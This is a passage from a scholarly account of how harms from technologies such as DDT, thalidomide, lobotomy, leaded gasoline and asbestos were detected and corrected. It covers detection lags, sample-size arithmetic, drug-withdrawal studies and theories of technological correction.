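### South Africa brings DDT back

South Africa began spraying houses with DDT in 1946 and covered all its malaria areas by 1958. In 1996 it switched to pyrethroids, synthetic insecticides modeled on pyrethrum. The choice was reasonable because pyrethroids do not persist like DDT and were working well in many other places.

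One of the most dangerous malaria mosquitoes, *Anopheles funestus*, then returned to the country. It had become resistant to pyrethroids but not to DDT, so it could survive on the newly treated walls. Serious outbreaks of malaria followed, and in 2000 the government brought DDT back. Malaria then fell to its earlier level. Given the mosquito's resistance, the changes in insecticide are the most likely main cause of the rise and fall, though weather and medical treatment also affect malaria and may have contributed.

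South Africa returned only partly to its old policy, keeping pyrethroids where they still worked and using DDT elsewhere. According to a parliamentary record published by the People's Assembly, this mixture also slows resistance because the mosquitoes do not all face the same chemical. After the Covid-19 pandemic, the government still considered DDT necessary.

The people DDT protects from malaria are also exposed to it in their homes. Researchers in South Africa found it in indoor air at least 84 days after spraying, and at high levels in villagers' chickens and the soil around their homes. Another study compared sprayed and unsprayed villages between 1995 and 2003. Mothers in the sprayed villages were 33% more likely to have a boy with a defect of the urinary or genital organs. The villages may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that DDT caused the defects. But bringing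 the chemical back may have caused harm, even though it helped control malaria.

### The treaty exemption

Diplomats were negotiating the Stockholm Convention while malaria was rising in South Africa. Some wanted a complete ban on DDT, but the final text exempts disease control where a country lacks a good alternative. A country that uses the exemption must register, follow World Health Organization guidelines and report every three years on how much DDT it uses. The treaty took effect in 2004 and aims to end DDT use eventually, but sets no date. South Africa's experience made governments more cautious about accepting a substitute before it had been shown to work.

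The treaty did not quickly reduce consumption. Bouwman and colleagues report that the world used more than 5,000 tonnes of DDT a year for disease control in the 2000s, with no substantial decline by 2009. About a fifth of the total went to controlling leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies. India used 82% of the total and by 2010 was the only country still making DDT. Nine African countries were using it in 2008, up from four in 2000, but several later stopped.

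Partial bans are hard to enforce, because DDT bought to spray in houses works just as well on crops. Sellers in some countries have illegally offered it for farming and termite control. In Bangladesh, people put DDT on drying fish to keep flies off, even though the country had banned the chemical.

The treaty's expert group has gradually moved toward ending the exemption. In December 2012 it still saw a need for DDT in specific places, according to IISD (2013), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. Belarus's Ministry of Natural Resources (2022) reports that in 2020 the group favored further steps toward a focused phase-out. The Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* lists a possible phase-out plan among the items for the group to review in 2026. Africa Fighting Malaria, which campaigns for access to DDT, praised African countries and India for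 rejecting a phase-out deadline at an earlier conference.

### Harms found after the bans

In 1972 nobody had convincing evidence that DDT caused cancer in people, and studies of breast cancer remained inconclusive for decades. In 2007, Barbara Cohn and colleagues published an analysis of stored blood that researchers in California had collected from pregnant women between 1959 and 1967.

Among women who had been 14 or younger in 1945, when DDT went on general sale, the third with the most DDT in their blood were five times as likely to develop breast cancer as the third with the least. The team found no such association among women who had been older than 14. This suggests that DDT is most dangerous before or during puberty, while the breasts are still developing.

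The study could not measure childhood exposure directly because the women were already adults when they gave blood, so the researchers inferred it from the women's ages in 1945. A finding in one subgroup can also arise by chance. But the result shows how earlier research could have missed a real danger. If only women exposed as girls are at risk, a study that combines them with women exposed as adults will find a weaker effect or none.

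The hearings could not have settled the question either. A girl who was 14 in 1945 was 41 in 1972, so most of the women in the younger group had not yet reached the ages at which breast cancer is common. Without the stored blood, researchers decades later would have had no record of how much DDT the women had in their bodies when its use was near its peak.

Other studies have linked exposure before birth to slower mental development. One measured DDT in the umbilical cord blood of 475 children and found that those with more of it did worse on tests of language and memory at age four. A 2009 review of 494 studies also found possible links to diabetes, miscarriage and poor semen quality, but the evidence on several of these is inconsistent. The later research makes Sweeney's conclusion that DDT posed no cancer hazard look much too confident.

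### The recovery of birds

Birds began to recover within a few years. The EPA's 1975 review reported that eggshells were returning to nearly normal thickness. Ospreys off Long Island, New York, had gone from raising 4 young a year to 26, while DDE levels in the birds and their eggs were falling.

Eagles also carried other pollutants, including PCBs, mercury and the insecticide dieldrin, so the DDT ban may not explain their whole recovery. The eggshells are better evidence of DDT's effect, because no other chemical that researchers tested thinned shells as much as DDE. In Sweden, which restricted DDT and PCBs at about the same time, DDT levels in wildlife fell faster than PCB levels, because most DDT pollution stopped when people stopped spraying, while PCBs continued to leak from many existing products. White-tailed eagles on the Baltic coast eventually recovered, and by 2007 there were enough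 bald eagles for the United States to remove them from its list of threatened species.

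## Why detection took years in some cases and decades in others

Specialists established within five years that thalidomide caused birth defects, but took about fifty years to establish that leaded gasoline harmed children. The table gives the main dates for all five technologies. A negative action lag means a restriction came before the proof was complete.

| Technology | Wide use began | First warning | Cause established | First effective national restriction | End of most use worldwide | Detection lag | Action lag |
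|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | November 1957 | June 1961 | Summer 1962 | November 1961 (West Germany) | End of 1962 | 4.5 years | About −0.5 years |
| Lobotomy | About 1943 | Between 1936 and 1943 | About 1950 (personality damage); about 1960 (no benefit) | December 1950 (Soviet Union) | Late 1950s | 7 or 17 years | None in most countries, which never banned it |
| Leaded gasoline | About 1930 | 1922 | Early 1980s | 1972 (West Germany); 1976 (United States) | By 2010 | About 50 years | −5 to −10 years |
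| Asbestos | About 1900 | 1898 | 1930 (asbestosis); 1955 (lung cancer); 1964 (mesothelioma) | 1972 (Denmark) | Not yet | 30, 55 and 64 years | 42, 17 and 8 years |
| DDT | 1945 | 1945 | About 1970 | About 1970 (Sweden); 1972 (United States) | About 2004 on farms; health use continues | 25 years | 0 to 2 years |

Only asbestos had a long action lag, the time between most specialists accepting the cause and the first country acting. For thalidomide, leaded gasoline and DDT, the first country acted at about the time most specialists accepted the cause, or earlier, so most of the delay came before they accepted it. Action lag doesn't include the time other countries took to act, which could be much longer, as it was in many countries for leaded gasoline.

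### Where the dates depend on judgment

Thalidomide's detection lag shortens to about three years if it is measured from the drug's sales boom in 1959. Lobotomy's lag depends on whether it is measured to the discovery of personality damage or to the later evidence that the operation did not help patients leave the hospital.

When the harm from leaded gasoline was detected depends on the standard of proof. Needleman and Gee's chapter quotes a 1988 report for Britain's Medical Research Council that still considered it impossible to conclude that lead at then-current urban levels was "definitely harmful." By that standard, detection took at least 58 years. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting a cause. It is also unclear which country acted first. West Germany set the first limit in Europe, but the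 Oxford Lead Symposium names Japan as the first country to regulate the additive.

For asbestos, the hardest choice is what to count as an effective restriction. Counting Britain's narrow and rarely enforced factory rules of 1931 would cut the 42-year action lag to one year. The end of use is easier to judge because world consumption has not stopped, though it has fallen by about 80% since 1980.

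These choices can change a detection lag by years or even decades, but under any of them, the harms of lead and asbestos took longer to detect than those of thalidomide.

### How many people it takes to reveal a harm

Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose *n* people use a product, and a fraction *p* of them would develop some illness without it. If the product multiplies the rate of that illness by a relative risk *R*, there will be *np*(*R* − 1) cases beyond the roughly *np* expected.

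The number of cases also varies by chance. For a rare illness, the standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is about √(*np*). The extra cases stand out if they amount to several standard deviations, say *z* of them. Setting *np*(*R* − 1) equal to *z*√(*np*) and solving for *n* gives the number of users needed:

n ≈ (z / (R − 1))² / p

A common choice for *z* is 3, because chance alone produces an increase that large only about once in 700 tries. Suppose the illness normally affects 1 person in 10,000. If the product raises the rate by a fifth (*R* = 1.2), about 2.25 million people must use it before the harm is detectable. Of these, 225 would have fallen ill anyway, and the product adds 45 cases, which is three times the standard deviation of 15. If the product doubles the rate, 90,000 users are enough.

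The formula fails when the number of cases is very small. For a relative risk of 50, it gives only 37 users, who would have an average of 0.2 cases among them, so most groups of that size would have none. A better method is to calculate how many users would produce a few cases. About 600 users would have three cases on average, compared with 0.06 if the product were harmless. The chance of three or more cases among 600 users of a harmless product is about 1 in 30,000.

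Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide through small clusters of rare limb defects. But when doctors at thousands of hospitals across a country watch for hundreds of conditions, some alarming clusters will arise by chance. A small cluster is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it can't prove a cause on its own.

A common illness is much harder to connect to a product than a rare one. Coca and colleagues describe the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, which went on the American market in 1999. Its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it damaged the heart and blood vessels. Many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks without taking the drug, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect it. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises that rate by half, the formula gives 3,600 patients followed for a year to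 detect the increase. A large trial can include that many patients, which is more than a single doctor will ever see.

Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare harms. Most of the main trials behind American drug approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news site. If a drug kills 1 patient in 5,000, about four out of five trials with 1,000 patients will include no such death.

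### When numbers were not the obstacle

Doll detected asbestos's effect on lung cancer in a study of only 113 factory workers, all of whom had worked in dusty conditions for at least 20 years. A study of a million new workers would not have shown the effect until enough time had passed for them to fall ill. The delay between exposure and disease therefore explains much of the 64 years it took to link asbestos to mesothelioma.

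Latency is a weaker explanation for the late detection of asbestosis, which Murray saw in 1899 in a man who had worked with asbestos for only 14 years. A careful study of factory workers could probably have found the disease long before 1930, but nobody conducted one.

The formula can't be used for leaded gasoline, because if everyone has been exposed, nobody can observe *p*, the rate without exposure. Comparing one exposed group with another will give a relative risk, *R*, close to 1, and the number of people needed to detect the harm grows without limit as *R* approaches 1.

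Even partial exposure in the comparison group makes harm much harder to detect. In the earlier example, garage workers had a relative risk of 2.5 compared with people who had almost no lead in their bodies, and by the formula, a study needs 200 workers to show it. Compared with city residents, their relative risk was only 1.25, and a study needs 3,600. Needleman and Gee warn that this problem is now much more common, because most people carry low levels of many chemicals.

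Lead poisoning was easier to identify when only some people took in lead. In the eighteenth century, people in parts of Devon, England, suffered from severe colic every autumn, while people in neighboring counties did not. The physician George Baker traced the illness to lead in the millstones that crushed apples for cider, and reported in 1768 that Devon cider contained the metal. Clergymen, mill owners and fellow physicians condemned him because cider was the county's main export.

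Lead's effect on intelligence also had to be detected by comparing groups of children, because it was not an illness that doctors could count. Detecting a five-point difference in average IQ at three standard errors takes about 160 children in each of two groups. Needleman's sample of more than 2,000 was large enough, but he had difficulty measuring past exposure and accounting for the effects of poverty.

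Lobotomy surgeons had enough patients early on but lacked a comparison group. If a quarter of patients would have gone home without surgery and the operation raised that to 35%, the formula requires about 225 operated patients, or roughly twice as many if the rate without surgery must be estimated from a comparison group of equal size. British surgeons had performed about 350 operations by 1943.

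For DDT, the main obstacle was measurement, because chemists could not detect tiny amounts of it in eggs until the 1950s.

### How exposure grows before anyone knows the cause

A delay does more damage if use of the product is growing. If the number of users doubles every *D* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a delay of *L* years. Over a four-year delay, the number of users grows 4-fold if it doubles every two years, 16-fold if it doubles every year, and 256-fold if it doubles every six months. Half of everyone who has ever used the product will have started during the latest doubling period.

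Growth slows when the market fills up, as happened early with leaded gasoline in the United States. Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* (2005) puts its market share at 90% from 1930 to 1976. Henderson had predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

Even in a saturated market, emissions can keep rising because people drive more. According to estimates in Needleman and Gee's chapter, lead emissions from road traffic in Europe rose from 31,000 metric tons in 1955 to 119,000 in 1975, doubling about every ten years. Each year's births also brought more children into contact with the lead already in soil and dust.

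Fast growth can help researchers find a harm sooner because the product reaches the necessary number of users earlier, but it does not shorten latency. Suppose a harm becomes detectable once 90,000 people have used a product for five years. If the number of users doubles every two and a half years, there will be 360,000 users by then. If it doubles every six months, there will be about 92 million, unless the market fills up first. In its account of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, PreventionWeb reports that people now adopt technologies faster than before, often worldwide, so risks may spread before anyone understands them.

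### How typical are the five cases?

Estimating how long detection usually takes requires a larger sample than five famous cases. The best samples come from medicine, where regulators keep records of what they approve and withdraw. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and journals for drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of suspected harm.

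| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of the reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The medians in the first two rows do not add up to the third, because a drug that is typical on one interval may not be typical on another. The intervals also differ from detection lag and action lag, because a first report is closer to a first warning than to an established cause. The time from report to withdrawal therefore includes both proving the harm and deciding what to do. Still, thalidomide's four years from launch to withdrawal were comparatively short. A quarter of the drugs stayed on the market for more than 34 years before any country withdrew them.

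For 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, which describe individual patients without a proper comparison group. The share was 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008. Most withdrawals therefore probably came before anyone had strong proof of harm, as with thalidomide, so a negative action lag may be normal for drugs.

The shorter intervals for newer drugs probably exaggerate how much detection has improved. The search covered withdrawals up to 2014, so the sample includes a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, whereas a drug launched in 1955 had almost 60. The sample therefore misses drugs from 2005 whose harms take 20 years to appear. Even so, Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent improvement since 1960 in the time from first report to withdrawal, and drugs whose harms were reported sooner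 were not withdrawn any faster after the report.

A study can avoid this bias by starting with every approved drug instead of only those withdrawn. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event: a withdrawal, a safety announcement or a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so most newly discovered harms led to a warning rather than a reversal.

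Withdrawals are somewhat more common in other samples. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 22 of the 528 new substances approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 (4.2%) later left the market, nearly all for safety reasons. Longer follow-up reveals more problems. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years.

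Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants to some treatments for serious diseases on preliminary evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way (69%) had a later safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. The 69% includes ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, so it is not comparable with Downing's 32%. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a later boxed warning, safety announcement or withdrawal.

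The most serious harms do not necessarily come to light first. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* examined a small group of dangerous reactions and found that doctors published the first reports a median of 7.5 years after the drugs were approved. A second report typically followed two years later. For five drugs that companies withdrew voluntarily, no one published a second report. Early withdrawal protects patients but can leave it less certain that the drug caused the reaction.

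Drug harms usually take several years to two decades to detect, much less time than the harm from leaded gasoline took. This is perhaps because doctors generally know who has taken a drug and can compare those patients with others who have not.

### Treatments that turned out not to work

Lobotomy resembles a different group of medical failures, in which doctors adopted a treatment before good trials had tested it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,017 trials that assigned patients to treatments by chance, which makes the groups similar at the start. It identified 396 established practices that a trial had found to be no better than an older or simpler alternative, a number equal to 13% of the trials.

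Almost half of those trials tested new treatments, so they could not count as reversals. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24% were reversals. A similar review of cancer research, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. These percentages can't be applied to all medical practices, because researchers are more likely to test treatments they already doubt.

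Doctors had long put tight, thigh-length stockings on patients to prevent blood clots in the legs, and national guidelines recommended them after a stroke. In a 2009 trial of more than 2,500 stroke patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who did not. About 5% of the patients with stockings had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others. As with lobotomy, doctors needed a comparison group to see that the treatment was not helping.

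A single trial can also be wrong. Systematic reviews, which combine the available studies, confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive for 28%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no review for the remaining fifth.

### The harms missing from every sample

Like the five cases, these samples include only harms that someone has found and acted on. The harms they miss are probably the hardest to detect.

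A small increase in a common disease is hard to detect, even when it affects many people. Suppose a product raises the rate of a disease from 1% to 1.1%. Researchers would have to follow about 90,000 users to detect the increase, and even then a small difference in income or smoking between users and non-users could explain the result. Yet if 100 million people used the product, it would cause 100,000 extra cases, far more than the number of children injured by thalidomide.

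Counting only the harms discovered so far also makes detection look faster than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 harmful products launched in the same year, half are found to be harmful after 10 years and half after 50. A historian looking back after 30 years would know about only the first half and would conclude that detection takes 10 years, when the true average is 30.

Other known harms have led to action in only some countries. Of the 462 drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. African countries withdrew the fewest. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines drugs that some countries had withdrawn but others still listed as essential.

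Some products on the lists may not belong there. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counted 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88, often for commercial reasons, safety concerns or both. Counting only the FDA withdrawals would miss some drugs that companies stopped selling because they damaged the liver, but counting all 166 would include drugs such as the anesthetic thiopental, whose manufacturer stopped selling it because American prisons used it in executions. It would also include doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy that left the market after lawsuits over suspected birth defects. Doxylamine was an ingredient of Debendox, the drug McBride wrongly blamed.

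False alarms are as hard to count as missed harms. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, examined 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation. It accepted only four as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, on food irradiation and on corn during an outbreak of leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed.

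That count of four is probably too low. To count a case as a false alarm, Hansen and Tickner required a government restriction and strong evidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Doxylamine would not qualify, because its manufacturer removed it. Strong evidence of safety is also rare. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Some of the undecided cases may therefore be false alarms that nobody has been able to confirm.

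## What the corrections depended on

Several scholars have tried to explain why societies correct some technological mistakes quickly and others only slowly or with great difficulty. Their theories assume that nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology, so people have to learn some of them by using it. The five cases are a rough test of what that learning requires.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

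David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty of correcting harmful technologies in 1980. While a technology is new, people could easily change or stop it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow." The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it harder to change.

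Collingridge called this hardening "entrenchment." A US Senate committee gave an example in the 1970s, quoted in Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1988). Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, causes cancer, but by then the industry built on it accounted for 1% of US gross national product. The committee thought regulation would have been far easier before manufacturers came to depend on the chemical.

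Collingridge expected people to make mistakes, so he advised them to prefer technologies that allow mistakes to be corrected cheaply and quickly. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list his warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and continuing to look for errors after a technology is established.

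Flexibility usually costs money. Suppose a town can build one large incinerator or several small ones. The large one would save £10 million over its lifetime, but if the design proved harmful, the town would lose those savings and pay £40 million more to correct the mistake. If the probability of harm is *p*, the large plant is the better choice only if 10(1 − *p*) > 40*p*, so *p* must be below 20%. Collingridge distrusted calculations of this kind because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a harm they have not thought of. He therefore considered flexibility worth paying for even when nobody had identified a particular danger.

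Thalidomide and leaded gasoline fit his account of entrenchment well. Grünenthal could withdraw a pill within hours, while the United States needed two decades to replace the cars and convert the refineries that used lead. *In conclusion*, the final chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, adds that the near-monopolies of leaded gasoline and asbestos prolonged the harm, because their low prices left out the cost of injuries and so discouraged substitutes. But companies can exaggerate entrenchment, as the American oil industry did when it predicted widespread refinery closures.

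The cases fit the other half of the dilemma less well. Clark warned about lead in exhaust before leaded gasoline went on sale, and Deane reported on asbestos dust when the industry was small. These warnings gave good reason to investigate, though they did not prove how much harm would follow. Collingridge recognized that people can also obstruct knowledge. Genus and Stirling describe how he called the domination of a research field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem," after the scientist who led the industry's research on lead.

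Lobotomy shows that a technology can be easy to abandon even though its harm is permanent. It needed little equipment and a hospital could stop using it at once, so it was highly flexible by Collingridge's measures. But nobody could reconnect the nerve fibers that surgeons had already cut. A full estimate of the harm from a mistake has to include the injuries people suffer before anyone notices the mistake.

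The dilemma also varies in severity. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have tended to manage risks better when they understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. Leaded gasoline is an exception, since doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but Genus and Stirling object that he did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence. Genus and Stirling also doubt that small, reversible steps are enough for problems such as climate change, which may require large, rapid changes.

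### Regulated trial and error

Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite many dire warnings. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and two threats to the atmosphere, and found that regulators had learned from mistakes much more successfully than the researchers had expected. They concluded that ordinary trial and error works well if the mistakes are bearable and clear information about them arrives fairly soon.

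With early insecticides, correction depended on how soon a harm appeared and whether growers had a reason to prevent it. Beekeepers noticed soon after the 1870s that orchard sprays were killing their bees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to wait until the blossom was over, and growers complied because they needed the bees for pollination. Arsenic from the same kind of spray also built up in the soil, but this took decades to affect crops, and in the meantime farmers saw only better harvests. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained more than 40 times the natural amount of arsenic, and young trees struggled to survive.

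If the two conditions do not hold, Morone and Woodhouse recommend creating them. They advise regulators to limit damage in advance, err on the side of caution, test for the most important risks and adjust the rules as they learn. The regulation of genetic engineering came closest to this ideal. In the 1970s scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. They prohibited the riskiest experiments and required the others to be contained in proportion to their danger. Then they tested worst-case scenarios and relaxed the rules when the results were reassuring.

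Morone and Woodhouse suggest trying several alternatives at once when information is likely to arrive late, as the builders of the atomic bomb did with methods for enriching uranium. Variety can also make harm easier to detect. Because East Germany refused to adopt thalidomide, researchers had a population without the drug to compare with those that used it.

None of the five technologies fully met the two conditions. Thalidomide's effects appeared quickly but were devastating for the children. Lobotomy's effects were visible at once, but doctors could not interpret them properly without comparison patients. Information about lead, asbestos and DDT came decades late. Morone and Woodhouse still regard pesticides as a partial success for trial and error, because the delay slowed learning but did not prevent it. They acknowledge that the country's good record might be partly due to luck, and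 that cancers from recent chemicals could still appear.

### Resilience and anticipation

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that modern societies put too much effort into preventing harm. *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means preventing harm, which works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience means building up resources such as wealth, knowledge and good organization, which help people recover from problems they did not foresee.

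On this view, rules that slow economic growth can cost lives, because richer people are generally healthier. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15% raise reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as eliminating every workplace hazard would. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, summarizes Aaron Wildavsky's complaint that regulators demand "trial without error," although people make technology safer by learning from mistakes.

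Resources created for other purposes helped people discover the harms of these five technologies. Patterson had built his clean laboratory to date the earth, museums had collected eggs long before anyone worried about DDT, and Selikoff relied on a union's ordinary membership lists. Societies with fewer scientists, archives and independent organizations would have had more trouble finding the causes.

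Resilience helped later generations much more than it helped the victims. Wealth could not regrow a child's arms or cure mesothelioma. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide showed that people can anticipate harm without knowing exactly what will go wrong. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

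Wildavsky and Wildavsky are least convincing about low doses. They argue that many poisons are harmless below some threshold and that current estimates of risk from low-level industrial exposure have "no validity whatsoever." Some substances certainly have thresholds. If alcohol had none, they point out, and 256 people each drank one ounce of liquor, one of them should die, because two gallons would kill a person. But with hazards such as lead, asbestos, tobacco and radiation, researchers found more kinds of damage than they first expected, and at lower and lower doses. The European Environment Agency calls this pattern "harm expansion" and considers it the usual one.

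### New technology as an experiment on society

Collingridge, Morone and Woodhouse, and Wildavsky mainly ask how a society can learn from its mistakes. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel also asks whether it is fair to the people exposed to those mistakes. He argues that introducing a new technology is a social experiment and should meet ethical standards like those for medical research. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) illustrates the idea with the iPhone. Although nobody knew what near-universal smartphone use would do to society, people didn't insist on years of trials, as they would have for a new cancer drug.

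Van de Poel thinks some ignorance will always remain after such trials, so he wants people to keep reviewing the decision to introduce a technology as its use spreads. In its description of his project, 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, criticizes both supporters and opponents of new technologies for treating their introduction as a one-off decision.

His framework has sixteen conditions, which he derives from the medical ethics principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and acting justly. Those responsible should monitor the effects, expand use gradually, and be able and willing to stop. They should inform the people exposed, let them withdraw, and give vulnerable groups extra protection. If they cannot reverse an injury, they should compensate for it.

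Leaded gasoline failed almost all of these conditions. The companies kept the word "lead" out of their advertising, the Public Health Service never carried out the monitoring its own committee had requested in 1926, and a child who lived beside a busy road could not withdraw. Medical ethics cannot simply be transferred to technology, because a doctor can ask each patient for consent, but a fuel that pollutes everyone's air would need the consent of the whole population. Van de Poel therefore asks for approval by democratically legitimate bodies, though this would still allow a majority to impose risks on people who object.

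### Six conditions for correction

These theories and the five histories suggest six conditions that make correction more likely.

| Condition | Where its presence or absence mattered most |
|---|---|
| Time for the harm to appear before exposure becomes widespread | Asbestos: mesothelioma takes about 40 years to develop, so builders had installed the material around the world before researchers recognized the danger. |
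| An unexposed comparison | Leaded gasoline: everyone had absorbed lead, so Patterson had to look for uncontaminated samples in old ice and other remains. |
| Investigators independent of the seller | Leaded gasoline: the industry paid for nearly all research on the additive until the 1960s, and few scientists could test Kehoe's theory. |
| A body able to order a stop | DDT: the EPA ended nearly all American uses in 1972, against the recommendation of its own hearing examiner. |
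| A substitute | Lobotomy: the operation declined abruptly once chlorpromazine gave doctors another way to calm patients. |
| Damage small enough to survive | DDT: enough eagles and ospreys remained for their populations to recover after the spraying stopped. |

Thalidomide is missing from the table because it met most of the conditions fairly well, which helps explain why its history was so short. The injuries appeared within months, many women had not taken the drug, McBride and Lenz did not work for its makers, and doctors had other sedatives.

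A missing condition usually delayed correction but didn't prevent it. The Soviet Union banned lobotomy before it had the antipsychotic chlorpromazine. American regulators began removing lead from gasoline before they had conclusive evidence that it harmed children, partly because lead also happened to ruin catalytic converters.

A body with the power to stop a technology was not enough either, since European governments could have banned asbestos decades before they did. Officials often acted only after somebody made inaction embarrassing, as *Welt am Sonntag* did over thalidomide and a television documentary did over asbestos in Britain. A free press and independent courts could reasonably be counted as conditions too, although they matter mainly because they help the other conditions work.

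Surviving the damage differs from the other five conditions because without it there may be no later chance to correct the mistake. The five cases cannot show what happens when this condition is absent, because the technologies did terrible harm to individuals but never threatened the ability of whole societies to investigate and respond.

### New facts or new standards of harm

People may turn against a technology because they discover new effects or because they judge known effects differently. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether its earlier defenders would have given it up if they had known the later facts. Doctors who prescribed thalidomide for sleep certainly would have, because nobody thought better sleep justified birth defects. That reversal therefore depended almost entirely on new facts.

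The dispute over lobotomy was only partly about facts. Evidence that surgery did not help people leave the hospital might have changed many doctors' minds, but more evidence of personality damage might not have, since they had recorded it themselves and still called the operations successful. Standards of consent have also changed. In West Virginia, patients escaped surgery if their families refused it, whereas doctors today would normally ask the patient. This change came after lobotomy declined in the 1950s, but it helps explain why the operation has not returned on the same scale.

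New facts about lead mattered only because people also accepted a broader idea of injury. Kehoe had looked for visible illness, while Needleman tested children who seemed well. Needleman's measurements could show a loss of IQ, but not whether the loss was trivial, as the industry maintained.

For DDT, the new standard was that harm to wildlife could justify restricting a useful chemical. In *Silent Spring*, Carson reported pesticide concentrations above 2,000 parts per million in California waterfowl. Morone and Woodhouse observe that no standard existed for judging such figures, but most readers were shocked. When Ruckelshaus overruled Sweeney in 1972, he disagreed with him about some of the facts and also gave wildlife more weight relative to farmers' needs.

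The reversal on asbestos depended mainly on new facts, but tolerance for risk also fell. A government today would be very unlikely to defend Britain's 1969 dust limit, under which officials expected one worker in a hundred to develop scarred lungs.

Technology can change the standards by which people judge it, which philosophers call techno-moral change. The mechanical ventilator is a common example. It can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, so doctors and legislators had to reconsider when a person is dead. The Mercatus Center's *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, a book that defends innovation against precautionary rules, argues optimistically that values have always evolved and that people adapt through trial and error until they reach "a new baseline."

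That adaptation can also conceal a harm. Doctors considered the lead in their patients' blood normal because nearly everyone had similar amounts. If people lower their expectations as fast as a technology makes things worse, they will see nothing to correct. In these five cases, standards mostly became stricter, partly because better instruments revealed damage that nobody could see before. But harms that people got used to would not be among these cases.

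### False alarms and the precautionary principle

Governments can also make the opposite mistake and restrict something harmless. Critics often blame such errors on the precautionary principle. Under the version San Francisco adopted in 2003, the city should not postpone protective measures against serious or irreversible threats merely because it lacks full scientific certainty. Andrews explains in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that precaution and ordinary risk management rely on similar assessments, but officials use them to decide whether to allow a technology at all under precaution, and how far and under what conditions to regulate it under risk management. Andrews thinks societies need both.

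Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that supporters of the principle assume a restriction will do more good than harm, when they ought to prove it. A ban may deprive people of something that protects them or push them toward a more dangerous substitute. South Africa's experience with malaria shows that this can happen even when the replacement seems sensible.

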